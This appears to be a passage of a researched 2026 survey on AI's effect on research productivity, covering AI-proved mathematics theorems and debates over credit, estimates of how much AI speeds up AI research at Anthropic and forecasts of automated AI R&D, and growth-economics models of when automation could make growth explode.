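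Aaronson regards this way of working as standard now. His example is Yupan Liu's AI-assisted paper on quantum proofs, which would have been a top result in 2025. Aaronson had almost forgotten it a few days after it appeared.

The clearest figures on cost and accuracy come from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. Even on a salary of $100,000, a full day of the expert's time costs about $400, more than 130 times the model's cost.

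The comparison leaves out the work of posing the problem precisely and checking the answer. Checking was harder than it looked, because the researchers first marked several correct answers wrong due to errors in the human solutions. At 98% accuracy, 1,000 calculations would include about 20 wrong answers, and someone would have to check all 1,000 to find them. Mathematicians don't have to do this checking when a proof is written in Lean.

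### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good test of understanding because nobody could solve it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that companies racing to solve problems will produce answers faster than mathematicians can discuss and simplify them, and that students will lose the problems they learn from.

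The declaration had more than 7,200 signatories within five days. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, wrote in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) that he agreed with much of it, and that he had learned a lot as a boy from failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He did not sign because some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, and he did not want to tell them, or himself, that this attitude was wrong.

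Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages by many people. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have judged mathematicians by their lists of papers for decades. He finds it strange to blame machines for being good at what universities reward.

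The objection is strongest for the Riemann proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. It is weaker for 3-SAT, where simpler proofs followed in days, and for the Unique Games Conjecture, where the proof contained a new construction. A theorem is still useful if nobody understands its proof. Number theorists have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results are now proved.

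The dispute also affects estimates of how much faster mathematics has become. Suppose other mathematicians spend 200 days explaining and simplifying the theorem in the earlier example. The whole process then takes 300 days by hand and 219 days with faster search and checking, a speed-up of only about 1.4 times.

### Credit and results per mathematician

Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% did in August, including 6% that credited it with a substantial contribution. By late November about half acknowledged using AI, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

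De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 papers that appeared in two branches of mathematics during one week of September. In 34.9% of them the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and 55.9% had no statement on AI at all. The true share in that sample was therefore between 35% and 91%. Part of the rise since April may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI. More authors will soon have to do so, because the publisher Springer plans to require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year.

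Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about who should get the credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves it for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out the traditional norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take responsibility for it. Nobody yet meets that standard for the Riemann proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford cares less about who makes a discovery than about whether it adds to public knowledge and understanding.

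These rules change any count of results per mathematician. In a hypothetical field, 100 mathematicians prove 100 theorems a year. A company's AI then proves 50 more, overseen by two employees at a total cost equal to 20 mathematicians' salaries.

| What the count includes | Theorems | People | Theorems per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only theorems with human authors | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| All theorems, but only the original mathematicians | 150 | 100 | 1.50 |
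| All theorems, plus the two employees | 150 | 102 | 1.47 |
| All theorems, with the company's spending as effective researchers | 150 | 120 | 1.25 |

The last row comes closest to measuring research productivity, but it requires knowing what the company spent on computing, including on failed attempts. The paper on spanning trees raises a similar but smaller problem. If credit is shared equally, each of its three authors gets a third of a paper, or a quarter if the AI counts as a fourth author.

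A count of theorems, like a count of patents, also gives each one the same weight. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis counts as one result, but many earlier papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems were hard, and those conclusions have lost their support.

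## AI used to speed up AI research

A language model that writes code and runs experiments can do some of the work of building the next language model. If the next model is better at AI research, it can do more of the work on the one after that. Most research tools cannot help to build their successors. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which does not help anyone design a better version of it.

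The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why one might not follow. Each improvement makes the machines better at research but may also make the next improvement harder to find.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

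In AI research, A can stand for the efficiency of the algorithms, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. A therefore doubled about every nine months.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and models become cheaper to run as fast as they become cheaper to train. When A doubles, the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers. S is then proportional to A, and the knowledge production function, g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β), becomes

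g = θ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 0.2, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%. If the first doubling takes nine months, the second takes 7.8 months and the tenth takes 2.6 months. All ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take a little over four years, compared with seven and a half years at a constant pace.

If the values are swapped, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The tenth takes 31 months, and all ten take 15 years. AI still does all the research and keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

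In the first case, the formula reaches infinity in under six years, which no real technology can do. Davidson and Houlden therefore included a limit on how efficient software can become when they modelled such an explosion in 2025.

Economists call λ/β the returns to research effort, or r, and the loop accelerates when r is above 1. With λ at 1, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about a third for the whole US economy but about 5 for computer chips. Better chips help engineers design the next ones, but progress in chip design has not become explosive, because people still supply most of the research labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could take over more of the work than earlier technologies have. They calculate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's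 computers could do the work of at least millions of such researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ.

Until AI can do the whole job, S grows more slowly than A. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency provides more machine labour for the tasks AI can already do, and greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If a 1% rise in A cuts that share by 0.5%, doubling A cuts it from 20% to about 14%. Because the tasks in this model are complements, extra machine labour helps little while many tasks still need a person.

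Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to accelerating its own development without more staff or computing power. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. For this acceleration to happen, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9% per point, based on engineers' reported gains. They think the gain per point has been rising, so a later estimate could reach 15%.

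### What counts as a research speed-up

The research speed-up is how much faster progress is with AI than it would be without it. If a laboratory takes six months to make an advance that would otherwise have taken 12, the speed-up is 2. Nobody can observe how long the advance would have taken without AI, so companies report things they can count.

Measures of AI's contribution to R&D can differ widely, as Anthropic's figures show. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By the second quarter of 2026, staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

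Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code makes each researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). Progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. With those weights, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher makes progress about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55).

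Even that may be too high, because AI can use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first developer trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the gain per researcher falls to roughly 2. Some of the code is also barely useful, like the dashboard in METR's survey. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 per researcher.

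Staff give higher figures, with Anthropic's employees reporting a median fourfold gain in their own output in a March 2026 survey. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked the company to publish the survey question and say how long people spent answering. METR (2026) had already concluded that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its framing and people's poor record at judging their own speed, as seen in METR's first developer trial.

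A laboratory can speed up its research without raising its research productivity, because it may be spending more on staff and computers at the same time.

### Estimates for one laboratory

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's abilities and risks, put the effect "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In August, the public version of a company report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a factor of at least 1.5 from the September system card for Claude Opus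 5.5 and about 1.7 from a later card for a Haiku model.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the danger from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

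METR's larger assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The assessment drew on internal data and about 15 interviews, and its main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR puts the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

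The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

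The ratio also reflects causes other than AI. METR thinks these probably contributed in late 2025, but it guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the evidence for it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's findings. The calculation is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. The same calculation with the 1.4 figure gives 1.3, the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Greenblatt had expected for the year.

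Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power still grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double total progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises this to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

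Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. The match is weak support because her figure depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to experiments. Using Greenblatt's weights instead of equal ones changes the range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

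### The forecast that changed in November

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. The group's forecasts barely changed in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

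METR's assessment reversed this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the scenario. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

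| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported gains from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much R&D work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

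The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the typical run that reaches 1.7 in November climbs faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 would require. Most of these methods depend on a single company's data or on METR's reading of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. Lifland and colleagues treat the surprise mainly as a sign that their model was wrong. The 1.7 figure could instead be too high, and METR's own results of 1.9 and 1.4 differ enough to allow that.

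### Returns to software research

All these forecasts assume that the loop will keep getting stronger, which depends on r. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three areas of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else held progress back, the pace would reach ten times today's within about 18 months.

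Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reached a similar conclusion from evidence on how fast research improves AI algorithms. But any estimate of r depends on past research effort, which is hard to count. AI laboratories hired more people and bought more computers in the same years. If an estimate credits people with progress that came from the computers, it will be too high for a world in which the number of computers is fixed.

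Under Greenblatt's weights, doubling the machine workforce while computing power stays fixed raises total research effort by only 46%. The loop then accelerates only if 0.55 · λ is greater than β, meaning r must be above 1.8. If Ho and Whitfill's range applies to people and computing power combined, only the very top of it is high enough.

### Whether researchers can do without more computing power

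Greenblatt's weights assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. The true value matters enormously, because full automation could multiply the research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and multiplies by k while computing power stays fixed, research effort multiplies by

(0.55 · k^ρ + 0.45)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the multiple is k^0.55.

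| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 12.6 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 35 times |

At 0.5, even unlimited labour would not raise effort beyond 2.2 times, and the loop would soon stall unless the company bought more computers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, the two are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. In a second version, which accounts for the size of the largest models, they are complements, with an elasticity below 1.

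The results can differ this much because full-size experiments need more computing power as the largest models grow. Suppose a laboratory's computing power for research grows tenfold, but the largest models also take ten times as much to train. The laboratory can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more full-size experiments than before. The second version is right if researchers can learn what works only by testing it at nearly full size.

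The data cannot show which version is right. Four laboratories over 11 years give at most 44 yearly observations, and some of the laboratories did not exist at the start. The records also end before AI did much of the research.

Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. But researchers can already use very small models to predict some large-scale results, and more research might improve those predictions. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. That helps less if companies use the freed computing power to train larger models, because full-size experiments then grow too.

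Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, lists data that would help estimate the elasticity but does not produce a new estimate. The list includes how laboratories divide spending between people, data, experiments and running AI for research, how fast their algorithms improve, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies have most of these figures but rarely publish them. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures.

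METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is more direct evidence, since METR saw some of the internal data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out. The finding also covers a company that keeps buying computers. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which on Greenblatt's weights raises research effort 1.6-fold a year even if labour does not grow. Progress could therefore stay very fast for a while even if the loop cannot sustain itself.

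### Benchmarks and research

Sceptics also doubt that test scores measure research ability. Most of the tests in AECI have a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. In April, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three mostly covering programming and mathematics. Companies train their models heavily on such tasks because the answers are easy to check, so scores may rise faster than the models' ability to choose a good research question.

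METR has also tested AI on a task closer to research, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. People needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1%, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models, which started from the March 2026 record and had budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. Newer models may do better, but the contest had a clear score, which should have suited AI.

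The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may not require AI to be good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI research takes place on computers and has many clear measures of success, so narrow gains might be enough to keep the loop going. But these gains might run out if AI becomes excellent at tuning existing methods but cannot find the new ones that further progress requires.

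Anthropic said in April that its gains were in engineering more than in research judgment. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI can now sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. They also note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle make up for tasks that are hard to automate, but nobody has data on which tasks those will be.

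A large training run can also last three months or more. If every new model needs a fresh run of that length, a company can train at most four successive generations in a year, however many AI systems do the research. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by using better algorithms to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

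## From research productivity to economic growth

Faster research at an AI company or in mathematics makes people richer only when it improves what the rest of the economy produces. Economists work out how much richer by applying the knowledge production function to a whole economy, where A is the economy's technology, measured by TFP, and S is its total research effort.

### Steady growth

The function is g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β). Suppose θ stays the same and research effort grows by n per cent a year. The growing effort pushes g up at a rate of λ·n, while the rising difficulty of research pulls it down at a rate of β·g. If g is high, difficulty wins and growth slows. If g is low, growth picks up. It settles where the two forces balance, at λ·n = β·g, so

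g = λ · n / β

Neither θ nor the number of researchers appears in this result. A world with twice as many researchers as an otherwise identical one has better technology, but both grow at the same rate in the long run.

For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1, with λ set to 1. That gives the following rates:

| Growth of research effort per year | Steady growth of technology per year |
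|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32% |
| 4.3%, the US average from the 1930s to the 2000s | 1.4% |
| 10% | 3.2% |

American TFP grew slightly faster than 1.4% a year over those decades and slowed towards the end, as the formula predicts. This is not an independent test, because β comes from the same data. The first row is more worrying, because research effort grew by 4.3% a year partly by taking a growing share of the economy, which cannot continue forever.

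US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, both before and after the arrival of electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post about an article by Charles Jones, raises the possibility that growth would have fallen below 2% without these inventions. AI might then be the next invention that keeps growth from falling.

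### A single gain and a continuing one

Suppose the number of effective researchers doubles overnight and then grows at its old rate. If λ is 1, a tool that doubles θ overnight has the same effect. Growth in A doubles at first, then gradually returns to its old rate. In the long run, A^β is twice as high as on its old path, so A is higher by a factor of 2^(1/3.1), or 25%. If effort grows by 4.3% a year, technology is about 10% ahead after ten years and 14% ahead after 16, and the rest of the gain takes decades. A single improvement would have to make research 8.6 times as productive to double the level of technology.

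A tool that keeps improving raises the steady growth rate. If θ grows by h% a year, steady growth becomes (h + λ·n)/β. With research effort growing by 1% a year, a tool that makes research 10% more productive every year raises growth from 0.32% to 3.5% for as long as the improvement lasts. The tool's cumulative effect on research productivity passes a doubling in the eighth year.

Most of the gains measured so far, such as the 9% from the motion sensor, were one-time gains. Bottlenecks can also turn a continuing gain into a one-time gain. A tool that gets 10% faster every year but only ever covers 40% of a project approaches the 1.67-fold limit described earlier. Even if this happened in every field, technology would end up only 18% higher than otherwise. For faster growth to last, the tool also has to cover more tasks.

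### Automating research one task at a time

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter first circulated in 2017, worked out what happens when it does. In their model, research consists of many tasks, each done by either people or machines, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. As the economy grows, machines become plentiful while people stay scarce, so the tasks left to people set the pace. If machines do a share b of the tasks, research effort is effectively

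S / (1 − b)^(1/(1−σ))

This is the same ceiling as in the bottleneck formula. At σ = 0.5, automating half of the tasks is equivalent to having four times as many researchers, and automating 90% is equivalent to having 100 times as many. This is because the researchers concentrate on fewer tasks, and fewer tasks remain to slow down the rest.

If automation reaches half of the tasks and stops, the fourfold gain happens once. With β at 3.1, technology ends up 56% higher and then grows no faster than before. But suppose machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining tasks every year. Effective research effort then keeps growing even if the number of researchers does not, and with λ at 1 steady growth is

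g = (n + q/(1 − σ)) / β

With n at 1% and σ at 0.5, growth is 0.32% without further automation, 0.97% if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and 3.5% if they take over 5%. At 5% a year, people would do less than 8% of the original tasks after 50 years. Growth would still be steady, because some tasks would always be left for people.

Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern in the production of goods. In one simulation, machines end up doing nearly everything, but their owners receive only about a third of national income and workers receive the rest. This happens because the things machines make become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy.

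The weak point is q, which Aghion and colleagues chose for their examples while writing that economists did not know enough to say how automation proceeds. Their argument for keeping σ below 1 is stronger. If machines could easily replace researchers, building more machines would be enough to make growth explode, even without new automation, and growth has not exploded.

### When growth explodes

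Writers use "singularity" to mean either growth that speeds up without limit but stays finite on any given date, or income that reaches infinity at a finite date. Which of these a model produces depends on what the machines in it do.

If machines do all the research but people still make the goods, research effort grows at the same rate as the number of machines, which grows with the economy at n + g. Steady growth requires n + g = β·g, so g = n/(β − 1). With β at 3.1 and n at 1%, fully automating research raises growth only from 0.32% to 0.48%. Aghion and colleagues show that income reaches infinity when research is fully automated and β is below 1.

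Machines that make all the goods, including more machines, have a larger effect. Suppose a machine produces goods worth 40% of its own cost each year, the economy reinvests 20% of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 3% a year. Once technology has doubled, each machine produces twice as much and the stock grows by 11% a year. If technology grows by 1.4% a year, it takes about 50 years to double.

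| What machines do | Growth with β = 3.1 and n = 1% |
|---|---|
| An unchanging share of research tasks | 0.32% a year |
| All research | 0.48% a year |
| All production of goods | Rises without limit but stays finite |
| All research and all production | Reaches infinity at a finite date |

In the last case, more machines do more research, which makes every machine more productive and lets them build still more machines. The finite date is only the point where the formula stops being usable. Trammell and Korinek reviewed several models of this kind and also concluded that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

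In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains the chapter as showing that growth takes off only if invention is fully automated. This holds when σ is below 1, but when σ is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. If machines do the same share of research tasks as of production tasks, growth explodes once that share exceeds β/(1 + β), which is a third when β is 0.5 and about 76% when β is 3.1.

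### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to quantify this kind of model. They use "weak links" for tasks that cannot stand in for one another. The Space Shuttle Challenger, for example, exploded because of a faulty rubber seal. They estimate that TFP growth in American businesses from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. In their data, machines improved at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people did. Automation raised productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

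They then ask what would happen if AI did some of today's work in unlimited amounts, at no cost. If that work accounts for a share s of GDP and nothing else changes, GDP rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Free software, 2% of GDP | Free cognitive work, a third of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |

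Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. They also cite Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, so the gain from free cognitive work could easily be twice as large as their preferred value implies.

The assumption that nothing else changes is also strong. The second column covers half of all labour, and the formula ignores what those people do once AI has taken over their work. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. Many of them would do the new jobs less well, so the gain would probably be between these figures.

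For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set β at 3, λ at 1 and σ at 0.3, and assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year. The simulations start in 2020. In one, AI continues the automation that American businesses have seen since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

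| | AI continues the past | Every machine improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement over people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060 |
| Effect if people must always do some tasks | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

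Whether machines can eventually do every task makes no visible difference to the slower simulation for 75 years. Economists could therefore disagree about whether machines will ever do the last few per cent of human work and still make the same forecast for this century.

The simulated growth rates are less robust than they look in the table. Growth explodes only if Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for the slower simulation and 2.06 for the faster one. Below 1, long-run growth is Φ·n/(1 − Φ), or 19% a year at Φ = 0.95, though the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate. At 0.90 the rate would be 9%, and just above 1 growth would have no upper limit.

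The evidence for Φ is also unusual. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took over each one, a step they call "heroic". If automation proceeded at half the speed ChatGPT gave, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the historical argument fails.

Their list of tasks also never grows. They argue that a newly invented task could also hold up production, so they treat a tractor as a new way of doing an old task, tilling the soil. That works for tractors, but it is harder to identify the old task that a video game performs.

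In May 2026, five weeks after the paper, Charles Jones presented slides in which the faster simulation reaches a growth rate of 13.0% at the point where the paper gave 9.6%, and growth keeps rising after that. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor dates the 13% to 2040 but expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner.

### Feedback between fields

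The calculation for fully automated research, in which growth rises only to 0.48%, includes the number of machines but not improvements in them. AI research makes the machines better at research, and the previous section discussed whether better software alone could sustain this loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when progress in each of several fields aids the others.

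As a simplified example, suppose a 1% rise in research effort eventually makes AI software 0.8% better and chips 0.3% better. If AI does all the research, a 1% improvement in either one raises research effort by 1%. If only software improves, each 1% rise in effort leads to a further rise of 0.8%, and if only chips improve, 0.3%, so in both cases the gains shrink with each round. If both improve, the further rise is 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

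Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop to this technological one, because a richer economy can pay for more research. In their model, growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years.

Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation takes about 40 years to reach the same point, mainly because the two models start from different assumptions. Jones and Tonetti assume that automation spreads gradually, at a speed taken from history, and the last tasks that need people delay the explosion. Davidson and colleagues start with software research already fully automated, which would have to happen first. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) compares the two approaches and notes that Davidson and colleagues get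 an explosion despite bottlenecks only if automation advances fast enough. Neither group has shown how fast automation will advance in fields that depend on physical experiments.

The two groups may agree about how good AI will become. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasts, found that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over how quickly AI will progress.

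### Gains outside research

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, published one of the lowest estimates in 2024. He calculated that AI would raise TFP by at most about 0.55% over the next decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI will take over by the average saving on that work. For example, saving 14% on tasks that make up 4% of the economy comes to 0.56%. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over ten years.

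Acemoglu's calculation covers existing work and leaves out faster research and new products. In *What AI means for growth and jobs*, Aghion, Bunel and Xavier Jaravel object that AI can also raise growth by automating the production of ideas. Even a modest improvement in research would have a large effect. If every field's research became 20% more productive tomorrow and industry used the results at once, the equation with β at 3.1 and effort growing by 4.3% a year puts technology 2.2% higher after a decade than it would otherwise be, which is four times Acemoglu's total. Real gains would arrive later, because new ideas take years to reach factories and hospitals.

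Some economists expect most of the benefit of AI to come from outside research. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and only a small part of that labour does research. A machine that does ordinary work raises output immediately, and the economy can use some of that output to build more machines. Research has diminishing returns, which are steep if β is 3.1, even when machines do it. This argument is persuasive if research improves machines only slowly, but much weaker if the feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe is strong, because the same research would then improve the machines that do ordinary work.

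### US productivity in 2024 and 2025

US nonfarm output per hour worked grew 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025 (Trading Economics, 2026). Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, written after the third quarter of 2025, put growth since the start of 2023 at 2.7% a year, well above trend. This acceleration began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, much too soon for faster research to have caused it.

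Shorter periods are even harder to interpret. According to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 but was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) later raised the quarterly figure to 5.2% because it had lowered its count of hours worked and left output unchanged. The change in hours also raised average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. The bureau then lowered its fourth-quarter figure from a first estimate of 2.8% to the 1.8% in its release, which Used Car News reprinted as *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

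Even Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.7 percentage points a year is smaller than the drop in growth between 2024 and 2025, and Acemoglu's estimate would be too small to see in the data. A large AI effect should be easier to see. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, income per person already grows by 4.2% a year in 2020 and by more than 6% in 2030. Growth of 2.1% in 2025 is far below that path, although growth so far would look the same if an explosion started later.

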